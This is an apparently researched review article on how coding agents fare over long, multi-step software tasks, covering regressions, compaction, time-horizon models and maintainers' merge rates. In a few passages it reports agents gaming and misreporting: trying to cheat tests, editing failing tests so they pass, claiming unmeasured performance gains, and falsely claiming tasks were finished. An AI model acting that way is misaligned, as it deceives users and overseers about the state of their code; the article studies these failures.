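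The agents remained able to write new features throughout a series, and the total number of new tests they fixed grew at a nearly steady rate. Their scores levelled off because regressions accumulated faster than the agents repaired them. In the runs with Claude Opus 4.6, regressions most often came from code that was in the right place but had faulty logic.

A much smaller experiment in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) shows the same pattern more clearly. Agents added a series of rules to a program. When the agents had no special instructions, the newest rule worked at 98% to 100% of checkpoints, depending on the program's design, but the full set of rules added so far worked at only 27% to 33%. Adding an AI reviewer didn't solve the problem.

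SWE-CI (the CI stands for continuous integration, or testing software after every change) gives agents more help. One agent looks at which tests the current code fails and writes up to five requirements. Another agent carries them out, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. Each of the original 100 tasks covers an average of 233 days and 71 commits of a real project's history. The published version has grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

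Even though every round drew on the test results, most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so for more than half. This standard is demanding because an agent fails if it breaks one test in 20 rounds, even if it repairs the damage in the next round. Chen and colleagues also found that newer models always scored higher overall than older ones from the same company. These models, like those in SWE-Milestone, date from early 2026 or before.

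### Is agent-written code harder to build on?

The decline has two possible explanations so far. Agents may write code that works but is hard to extend, or they may leave faults that get in the way of later changes. To tell these apart, researchers have to give an agent the same task twice, once in code written by humans and once in code written by agents.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, did this with a method called CodeThread. They took tasks from four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, and deleted the bodies of the functions each task concerned. An agent rewrote the functions, and the researchers kept its version only if it didn't already solve the task and passed all the tests that the original code passed. An agent running the same model then attempted the task twice, once with the rewritten functions and once with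 the human originals.

The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent did worse with agent-written code than with human-written code. The largest gap was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM-4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, and the average over all 16 was about 4 points. GPT-5 did slightly better with agent-written code on two benchmarks. Each attempt ran only once, so some of the individual gaps are probably due to chance. But in the 454 cases where the agent solved the task with only one of the two versions, it succeeded with the human version 64% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance.

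Patel and colleagues compared the human and agent versions of the first step. When the agent had changed how the code handles invalid input or errors, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.8 times as high. Differences in complexity and length didn't predict which version would lead to success, so untidiness didn't explain the gap.

In the billing program, for instance, the original function might stop with an error if an invoice line has no price, while an agent's rewrite might treat the missing price as zero. If no test covers that case, both versions pass. If the next task is to list all invoices with missing prices, an agent that relies on the error to find them would find none.

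Such differences are only part of the explanation. All the factors together accounted for little of the variation in outcomes, and an AI judge traced the failing test to a difference in input or error handling in only about a fifth of the cases it examined.

### Faults inherited from earlier tasks

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let faults in an agent's code carry over into later changes instead of filtering them out. Their test, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on code with the developers' earlier changes and once on code with its own, each time in a new session. The team ran five agent systems, including Claude Code, with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of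 attempts.

Agents were 5.6 percentage points less likely to solve the new task when they started from their own code. This gap is probably not due to chance, because on the first task, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points and in the opposite direction. When the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap grew to 14 points. Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs of attempts by whether the agent's starting code passed those earlier tests.

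| Agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Gap on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

In two-thirds of cases, the code that agents started from already failed earlier tests. Agents almost never repaired these faults, which also interfered with new tasks. In one project, an agent's first change split some input into lines incorrectly. On the next task, the same agent succeeded when starting from the developers' code but failed when starting from its own, because it reused the faulty logic. When the starting code passed the earlier tests, agents had no clear disadvantage from building on their own work.

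The two-thirds figure includes cases in which an agent never solved the earlier task, as well as cases in which it broke something that worked. Agents solved the first task only about 43% of the time, so 57% of the second tasks began with the first still unsolved. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. Most of the problem therefore seems to be unfinished work, and it should shrink as models solve more tasks at the first attempt.

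Pan and colleagues recommend that agents confirm all earlier tests still pass before finishing a change. This is sensible, but the agents in the experiment couldn't have done it because the tests were hidden. On a real project, agents could usually run the developers' tests, but this wouldn't check rules that nobody had written a test for.

### Is untidy code the obstacle?

CodeThread found that code that passed its tests still put the next agent at a disadvantage. SWE-Maintain found no clear disadvantage, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. For the 647 pairs in the last row of the table, the range of plausible gaps on the new task is −4.0 to +1.1 points, which just includes CodeThread's average of about −4. When all the earlier tests must pass as well, the range is −0.9 to +5.5 points, which makes a disadvantage of about 4 points unlikely.

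The tasks also differ. SWE-Maintain uses small projects, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the developers' own changes had a median of 17 lines. In CodeThread, the gap was about 4 points for bug fixes and about 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Larger changes may expose problems that small ones don't.

Another limitation of SWE-Maintain is that its 647 pairs are the cases in which the agent had already succeeded. *Everything but the Software* (2026) points out that the researchers selected these cases rather than repairing a random sample of faulty ones. The result therefore doesn't show how much agents would gain from having their earlier mistakes fixed.

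Still, in both studies, untidiness as researchers usually measure it wasn't the main obstacle for agents. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including size and complexity, and none clearly predicted that the next task would fail. But an earlier change to the same functions that the next task needed roughly doubled the odds that an agent would solve a task it had failed with the developers' code.

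In SlopCodeBench's data, erosion also had almost no correlation with success at the next checkpoint (−0.02). The instructions that cut GPT-5.5's erosion by more than half didn't raise its score. GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher than GPT-5.5 on new requirements even though its code is more eroded (0.66 compared with 0.49).

Faulty behaviour that no test catches is therefore a better explanation for agents' failures than messy code. The claim that agents fail because their code becomes too messy to extend is poorly supported. In CodeThread, the faults are small changes in how the code handles unusual input. In SWE-Maintain, they are mostly in earlier work that was wrong from the start.

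Tidiness may still matter. Erosion had a weak positive correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.17), and program length had a much stronger one (0.50), so bloated code does seem to be more expensive to change. CodeThread and SWE-Maintain also stop after two and three steps respectively, which may be too soon for the effects of bad organisation to show. Complexity scores can't detect a design that is neat but wrong for what comes next, such as a text search in a tool that will later need to parse structure. In all these experiments the next programmer was another agent, so none of them measured how hard a person would find it to take over the code.

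### Signs in real projects

If AI tools make code more complex, human projects should have become more complex as the tools spread. Orlanski and colleagues checked 321 of their Python repositories with enough history before and after January 2024, when AI assistance was becoming common. Erosion was higher afterwards in 59% of them. The typical increase was 0.014, about half of what an agent adds in a single checkpoint. Verbosity barely changed.

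This is weak evidence about AI. The researchers didn't determine which projects used AI tools or how much, and code often becomes more complex with age. Much of the later period also predates the wide use of agents such as Claude Code and Codex. A better test would follow projects from the date they adopted an agent and compare them with similar projects that did not.

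## Why do long runs go wrong?

An agent that begins a new session for every task loses its understanding of the project each time. Keeping one session going for hours doesn't solve this, because the agent can also lose track of what it knows partway through. Long runs also fail for other reasons, such as a bad plan, an early mistake or stopping before the work is done, and each needs a different remedy.

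### When the context window fills up

Suppose the billing company asks an agent to move all its invoices to a new database, which will take many hours. This time the request includes the maintainer's rule that invoices already sent must keep their old totals. The agent reads several dozen files and runs the tests, which print thousands of lines each time, and the harness adds all of this to the context window. The agent tries to copy every invoice at once, but the copy fails after 40 minutes because the oldest invoices have no currency recorded. The agent then copies those separately, which works.

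When the context window is nearly full, compaction replaces hundreds of thousands of tokens with a summary of a few thousand, written by the model. The summary gives the goal, the changed files, the state of the tests and the next steps. It leaves out why the agent copied the invoices in two groups, and it shortens the maintainer's rule to "totals must be correct".

An hour later, the agent tidies its copying script by merging two steps that seem unnecessarily separate. The copy fails again after 40 minutes. The agent also finds old totals that don't match the current rounding method, and recalculates them because nothing in its context window explains why they should differ.

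A model has to write its summary before anyone knows which details will matter. The goal and the current state of the work are obviously worth keeping. A failed attempt is easy to drop because it seems to be over, but the agent needs a record of it to avoid trying the same thing again. Reasons, exceptions and exact wording are also easy to drop, because the summary reads just as well without them. An agent can reopen a file to recover a detail of the code, but it can't recover a reason that existed only in the conversation unless the harness stored it elsewhere.

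Compaction can also end a run with an error. In *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents build a small web server and then change it in response to up to 100 successive requests. To compact the context, the harness OpenCode prompts the model for only a summary, but some models responded with tool calls. OpenCode treats this as an error, which ended 8 of 20 runs with Nemotron Super and 5 of 20 with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

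The most direct figures on compaction come from *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 very large tasks, including writing a C compiler, building a copy of the chat service Slack, and rewriting Kubernetes in another programming language. The researchers estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task, and give the agents two to ten hours. Thirteen combinations of model and harness each tried every task five times, and none succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts.

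With one of the harnesses, Terminus 2, none of the 71 scored runs that included a summary succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the runs without one. At that rate, we would expect about six successes in 71 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the harness summarizes only runs that have already gone on for a long time, often because the agent is stuck. To show that summaries cause failures, researchers would have to continue the same sessions both with a summary and with the full text in a larger context window.

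Token counts can overstate how far long runs exceed the context window. SWE-Marathon runs used 27.2 million tokens on average, but this total counts the whole conversation again each time the harness resends it. If every round adds 1,000 tokens, the conversation is 200,000 tokens long after 200 rounds, but the harness has sent 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) tokens, or about 20 million. A run of 20 million tokens can therefore fit in a window of a million without compaction.

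### How fast does success fall with length?

Even an agent that forgot nothing would fail more often on longer tasks, because they offer more chances to go wrong. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counting in the minutes a human would need. If the agent gets through one hour with probability q, it gets through t hours with probability qᵗ. Since this probability is one half at the 50% time horizon, h:

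chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same pattern, and h corresponds to their half-life.

METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the website AIgazine. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives t = 14.5 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 4.7 hours. Under the formula, any agent's 80% horizon is 32% of its 50% horizon.

METR's 2025 paper found a four- to sixfold gap between 50% and 80% horizons, which is wider than Ord's formula predicts. The gap was wider still for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, compared with the 93 minutes Ord's formula predicts. These estimates are very uncertain, though. For Opus 4.6, METR's range of plausible 50% horizons runs from six hours to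 nearly 98 hours.

By February 2026 Ord had given up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one more number, k, to the formula:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values clearly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, the failure rate ten hours into a task is 40% of the rate one hour in. The table shows the chances of success each value implies.

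| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

With a k of 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, closer to the measured 27. The choice of formula matters much more for very high reliability. Ord notes that METR's S-shaped curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and it predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Nobody can tell from the present data which is right, so it is unclear how short a task must be before an agent almost never fails.

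A falling failure rate can result from tasks differing in difficulty for reasons other than length, even if agents don't become more careful as they work. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, with a half-life of 20 hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is about 3.2 hours, and its 80% horizon is 41 minutes, compared with 63 minutes for a single constant rate with the same 50% horizon. The hard tasks lower its success rate at short lengths, while its successes at long lengths come almost entirely from the easy tasks.

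There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. On most of METR's tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than on software and research tasks. In a test built from paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success and the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes.

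Missing project context probably has the same effect. An agent that doesn't know the rule about old invoices is likely to change them incorrectly, whether the change takes one hour or ten. A time horizon measured on self-contained tasks doesn't include this risk.

### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Failures might also cluster because one mistake makes the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper cited by Sobal and colleagues, tested models that were given the plan and all the necessary knowledge in advance, so they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the run got longer. The paper attributes this to self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. This is plausible, since a language model continues the text it is given.

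A steady error rate seems to explain the StaminaBench results more simply than such a decline does. Sobal and colleagues tested seven models whose weights anyone can download. When a run ended at the first failed request, the best, GLM-5, completed an average of only 6.2 turns, counting the initial server as one. An agent with a constant 14% chance of failing each turn would get equally far, and every request after the first combines five separate changes. The researchers suspect that agents pay less attention to their instructions as the conversation grows. One common error was to accept an empty value where the instructions forbade it. But most runs failed within the first few requests, before the conversation had grown very long.

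Feedback made a large difference. GLM-5's average in OpenCode rose from 4.5 turns to 57 when it received detailed test results and could retry each request twice. The average was 10.7 when it received only a notice that the tests had failed.

A mistake can also do damage when it is not in the context window, because it remains in the code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) isolates this effect with ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The two Amazon researchers made 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation but keeps the code from the previous one. Hidden tests check the code after each request, but the agent is not shown the results.

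On average, the agents completed 95% of requests that they received one at a time but only 51% of the chains. This difference alone doesn't show that one mistake makes later ones more likely. An agent with an independent 95% chance on each request would get all 20 requests in a chain right 36% of the time, which is close to the 39% of attempts in which nothing went wrong. The 51% is higher because it also counts chains in which the agents made mistakes but had fixed them by the end.

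The better evidence is how often agents succeeded on a request when earlier ones were still failing.

| Model | No earlier request failing | One failing | Two failing | Three or more failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

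Part of the decline is because hard requests tend to cluster. To account for this, Cuadron and Gupta also had agents try the same requests on the developers' own code. The agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often there than on code with an undetected mistake. When the earlier code had passed all its tests, it made little difference whether an agent or a person had written it, and the average gap was one percentage point. SWE-Maintain found similar results with weaker models and shorter sequences.

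The agents rarely noticed that something was wrong. When models judged finished changes, half of which were faulty, they were right 53% of the time. Telling the agents once that verification had failed and giving them one chance to repair the work raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Starting a new conversation on the same faulty code without that message didn't help, so the agents needed to be told that a mistake existed. However, repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point by 3 to 9 points.

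This experiment can't settle whether current models still show self-conditioning, because each new conversation removes the earlier errors from view. It does show that mistakes left in the code hold back even the strongest models tested. The projects are mostly small, and models wrote the request descriptions, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a large company codebase.

### Forgetting, bad planning and stopping early

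In the database example, restoring one sentence about the two groups of invoices would have prevented the second failed copy. An agent with a bad plan would keep failing even with a complete record of its work. An agent that stops early may need only a check showing that the job is unfinished. Benchmarks of long tasks give some idea of how common these problems are, though few clearly distinguish between them.

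Planning appears to matter a great deal in *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which has 20 tasks drawn from university assignments and real engineering work. A task involves about 100 files and 15,000 lines on average and takes an expert over 1,000 minutes. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 16.7% of its attempts. In 38% of its attempts, it completed less than 30% of the required steps.

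These runs were short, at about 18 minutes each for Opus 4.6, so an overflowing context window is unlikely to explain most of the failures. When people gave the agent a plan without code, its success rate rose to 58.3%, and it finished slightly faster. But a plan from someone who understands the task may contain facts about it that the agent had failed to work out, as well as the order of the steps. Showing the agent its test results and letting it try again raised the success rate almost as much, to 55%, but took more than twice as long.

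Feng and colleagues also read 50 failed runs. Often, an agent made a superficial fix, ran the same command, got the same error and repeated this until it ran out of steps. The agent could still see the error but didn't conclude that its approach was wrong. Other agents blamed their code for faults in the computer's setup. Some agents also forgot earlier constraints in longer runs, but the researchers don't report how often.

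*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit, so its scores show how far an agent got. Its 46 tasks range from repairing a faulty climate-data program to playing chess, and agents had 90 minutes for each. A task counted as solved if the agent earned at least 95% of the credit for it. The best of 17 models, Grok 4.5, solved 28.3% of the tasks. In 79% of the unsolved runs, the agent ran out of time, and in 19% it stopped by itself.

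Most of the agents that ran out of time were far from finished, with average credit between 10% and 35% depending on the model. Compaction probably wasn't the main reason. An average run used 9.8 million tokens over 239 rounds, so the harness sent about 41,000 tokens per round, far less than current models' context windows hold.

In October 2026 the same team published *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, which has 77 tasks, a three-hour limit and a check of the agent's progress every 30 minutes. GPT-6 Astra came first with 48.1%. Most of the tasks it solved were new: it completed 24 of the 30 new tasks in which agents reconstruct a program from examples of its output. Agents still failed most of the other 47 tasks, nearly all of which came from the first version. GPT-6 Astra solved 13 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 14. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved seven of the original 46, but with half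 the time and before the team repaired some faulty tasks.

The regular checks show that agents usually kept making progress. Average credit rose from 29% after half an hour to 43% at the end, and even in unsolved runs it was higher after three hours than after one. Li and colleagues found that the final score was clearly lower than an earlier one in 65 of 1,145 runs, mostly in games and puzzles. If forgetting often led agents to ruin finished work, there should be more such runs. Forgetting could still slow an agent down without lowering its score, for example by making it investigate the same fault twice.

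Giving the model more time is also expensive, because the conversation keeps growing. The third hour accounted for about half of all spending but only a fifth of the solved tasks.

In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 sorted 526 failures from about half the tasks into five categories.

| Main reason for failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The submitted code didn't work | 41.6% |
| Time ran out | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to cheat the tests | 15.4% |
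| The agent stopped early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 4.0% |

Forgetting and bad planning are not among the categories, so either could be causing the failures in the two largest. An agent may repeat a call because it has forgotten the result, or because it has no better idea, as in the loops that Feng and colleagues describe. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Claude Code succeeded in 41.9% of the runs with the least consecutive repetition, but in only 3.2% of those with the most. With Terminus 2, 32% of all calls repeated an earlier one, though some of these were surely useful, such as running the tests again after an edit.

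Stopping early may be more common than these figures suggest. In the second version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the harness checks each claim that a task is complete and sends the agent back to work if the claim is false. GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim after seven minutes, and in unsolved runs it claimed to be finished 24 times on average. Across all models, 92% of claims of completion came from runs that never passed.

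In ordinary use, most coding agents are not checked by a hidden test that would make them keep working if the job is unfinished. The run ends the first time the agent falsely claims to be done, and the user receives that claim as the final report.

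## Is code that passes its tests acceptable to a project's maintainers?

Most of the benchmark scores so far count a change as successful if it passes its tests, but maintainers reject plenty of code that works.

### What a reviewer looks for

In the invoice example, the agent corrected the rounding in both the main calculation and the printing code's copy of it. A reviewer might want the printing code to call the main calculation instead, so that future changes only have to be made once. The reviewer would also check whether new names match the rest of the project, whether the documentation still describes the old rounding, and whether the agent changed more than it had to. Agents often make unnecessary changes. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) counts 2,717 unneeded edits in 6,724 agent-written fixes that passed their tests.

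*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example of working code that a maintainer would reject. The task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the other lines straight to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there.

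A reviewer also decides whether to make the change at all. In March 2026, Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, wrote about using GitHub's Copilot coding agent on .NET, the company's platform for building and running programs. One request was to make .NET reject certain odd search patterns that it had always accepted. The agent made the change neatly and edited the tests that now failed so that they would pass. When Toub read those tests, he realised that they recorded a deliberate decision to accept the patterns, so he closed the pull request.

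Many such standards are unwritten project knowledge. The .NET programmers avoid testing the exact wording of error messages, because the wording may be translated and the test would then fail on, say, a computer set to Japanese. Toub writes that the team had to spell out decades of testing habits like this one for the agent.

### METR's first comparison

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares whether code passes its tests with whether maintainers would accept it, using 18 issues from two projects in METR's trial with experienced developers. The issues had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. A simple agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed, give or take 19 points.

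METR staff then read one solution for each of 15 issues and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that these four would need an average of 26 more minutes of human work each, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for a whole issue.

Four solutions is a very small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. They also didn't apply the checklist to human changes, so we don't know how many of those would have failed it.

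### Would maintainers merge the solutions?

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), fixed most of these problems. Four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which their projects had already merged. They were not told who had written each change.

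They accepted only 68% of the human changes. Some of this is probably a matter of taste, since they rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average. They also had to judge old code without the projects' usual automatic checks. An agent shouldn't lose credit for failing a review that a third of good human changes fail too, so METR adjusts for it:

adjusted merge rate = share of the model's solutions that maintainers accepted ÷ 0.68

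A model therefore scores 50% if the maintainers accept 34% of its solutions. METR counted solutions that failed the tests as rejected. In a separate check of such solutions, a valid fix had failed the tests for only one of 27 issues.

Merge rates were on average 35 percentage points below the test scores, or 24 points after the adjustment. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, and that maintainers would have merged its solution on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers accepted roughly four in ten of the solutions that passed, compared with seven in ten human changes.

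METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human changes. That rate is based on only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap also appeared in each project separately, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. The gap is therefore very unlikely to come from fussy reviewing alone.

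Some of the rejected solutions had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others passed every test but broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem. The merge rate hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Claude models released around the same time.

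METR also recalculated time horizons from these results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant getting the maintainers' approval. Both numbers are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length.

The agents had a single attempt, whereas human authors usually revise their work after comments. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that public pull requests often grew out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. An agent that gets only the text of the issue misses what the human author learned from them. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, so the results describe first drafts, not the limit of what the models could do.

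### Evidence on newer models

METR's *Notes*, which runs to mid-November 2026, lists no repeat of the study with newer models. One objection in the online discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* is that the study stops at Sonnet 4.5 and so misses a noticeable jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR found signs that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only the best model at each date. The study can't show how large the gap between merge rates and test scores is now.

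The closest later evidence is FrontierCode, a June 2026 benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. They listed what they would check in a review and marked some items as reasons to reject the change, and a solution that fails any of those items scores zero. Ordinary tests check the code's behaviour, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Tests the agent writes must also fail on the old, faulty code, since a test that passes there doesn't detect the fault.

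Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150, which implies about 87% on the 50 easiest. Its low score on the hardest tasks is therefore weak evidence of how it handles everyday changes. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest tasks.

These scores combine faulty behaviour with poor quality, so they don't show how often working code was unacceptable. They also have no counterpart to METR's 68%, because the maintainers who set the standards also wrote the sample solutions used to calibrate them. Both models now have successors. Cognition has also revised the test, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* uses only results from the revised version.

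### Copilot's pull requests in dotnet/runtime

Toub's account covers real requests to an agent, with maintainers who could ask for revisions. The repository, dotnet/runtime, contains the core of .NET and has about 14 million lines. Between 19 May 2025 and 22 March 2026, its maintainers had the Copilot agent open 878 pull requests. They merged 535, another 253 were closed without merging, and 90 were still open. Excluding those still open, 67.9% of the agent's pull requests were merged, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft employees and 79.7% for outside contributors.

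Toub himself warns against reading this as a contest. People chose what to give the agent, mostly well-defined jobs, and kept much of the work that needs judgement. They also used it to try out ideas that they might never have built by hand. The merge rate depended on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Pull requests | Merged, of those decided |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or cleaning up code | 77 | 84.7% |
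| Writing tests | 99 | 75.6% |
| Reorganising code | 86 | 69.7% |
| Fixing bugs | 317 | 69.4% |
| Adding features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Improving performance | 46 | 54.5% |

Removing obsolete code leaves few design decisions open. In performance work, the agent could write complicated code when told exactly what to do, but it was poor at working out whether the result was faster. It sometimes claimed large gains that it hadn't measured. It also struggled when a task required judging how a decision would affect other parts of .NET. The maintainers gave up on one attempt to switch to a Windows encryption component after more than 20 commits.

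The report's best-known figure is the rise in the merge rate from 38% to 69% after the team prepared the repository for the agent. Toub concludes that "preparation matters more than the model". But the team began these preparations in May 2025, and the agent opened only 24 pull requests that month, so the 38% is based on about 20 cases. Before the changes, a firewall also stopped the agent from downloading what it needed to build the program, and it was submitting code that it couldn't compile. The team fixed this at about the same time as it wrote the first instructions.

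The team kept adding instructions for ten months, on testing habits, documentation and much else. From June 2025, the monthly merge rate stayed between 59% and 72%, rising only slightly towards the end, when the models had also improved. Perhaps the instructions allowed people to hand over harder tasks, which could have kept the rate from rising further. The merge rates show that an agent needs to be able to build and test its work, but they are weak evidence for the value of written conventions. Toub's better evidence is that particular mistakes became rarer after the team added instructions forbidding them, though he gives no counts.

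Maintainers added their own commits to 52% of the agent's merged pull requests, compared with 10% of merged human ones. Only about 30% of the agent's merged pull requests needed no commits beyond its initial attempt. The merge rate was 86% for pull requests with human commits and 55% for those without. People are more likely to repair a change they already want, so human help may not explain the whole 31-point gap.

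Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the 253 closed pull requests by the reason they were closed. It classified 112 as drafts that expired after 30 days without a review and only 41 as taking a wrong approach. Toub doesn't count the expired drafts against the agent, and reviewers were short of time. He once started nine pull requests from his phone on one flight, which he estimates created five to nine hours of reviewing. But a maintainer may also ignore a draft because it looks unpromising at a glance, so some of the 112 were probably failures.

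A project's age isn't enough to predict how well an agent will do there, even though a young project has less history to know. The agent's merge rate was 77.3% in a software kit that Microsoft started in 2025 and 74.7% in Roslyn, a compiler project with decades of history. Aspire, begun in 2023, had the lowest rate of the seven repositories Toub compares (64.8%).

### Merge rates across GitHub

Most of the larger studies draw on AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents in 116,211 repositories (*AIDev*, 2026). The pull requests date from before August 2025, so all the results below concern agents that are now well over a year old.

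The middle column of the table gives merge rates from *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) for all closed pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars. The right-hand column is calculated from counts in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) for projects with at least 500 stars. These counts leave out pull requests on which no human commented.

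| Author | All closed, 100+ stars | With a human comment, 500+ stars |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 85.8% | 71.0% |
| Cursor | 74.6% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Devin | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 55.0% | 58.7% |
| People | 82.6% | – |

These figures are no basis for ranking the agents, because the results vary with the selection of pull requests. Codex appears to do better than people in the middle column, but its lead over Cursor disappears in the right-hand column. Copilot's merge rate also varies, from 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) to 68% in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026). In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), which uses another selection, pull requests by Claude had better odds of merging than those by Cursor, Copilot or Devin.

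Many agent pull requests are also merged too quickly for the merge to be evidence that an independent maintainer examined the code. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that 58% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Among merged agent pull requests that drew a review or comment, the median time to merge was 2.2 hours. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, a pull request appears under the name of whoever started the agent, and the same person may also merge it, perhaps having read the code beforehand.

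Each project's own practices also matter a great deal. About two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stayed open came from differences between repositories, even after Russo controlled for the agent and the size of the change. Repositories also differed more in how long they kept agents' pull requests waiting, and in how often they rejected them, than they did with human pull requests. An agent's average merge rate therefore depends heavily on which projects its users work on.

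### Why people reject agents' pull requests

Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people. Nobody gave a reason for 68% of the rejections, and this was nearly as common for people's pull requests (62%) as for agents' (69%). The most common stated reason was that the project had adopted another solution, which explained 9% of the agents' rejections and 16% of the people's. Some of the agents' pull requests were experiments that nobody meant to merge.

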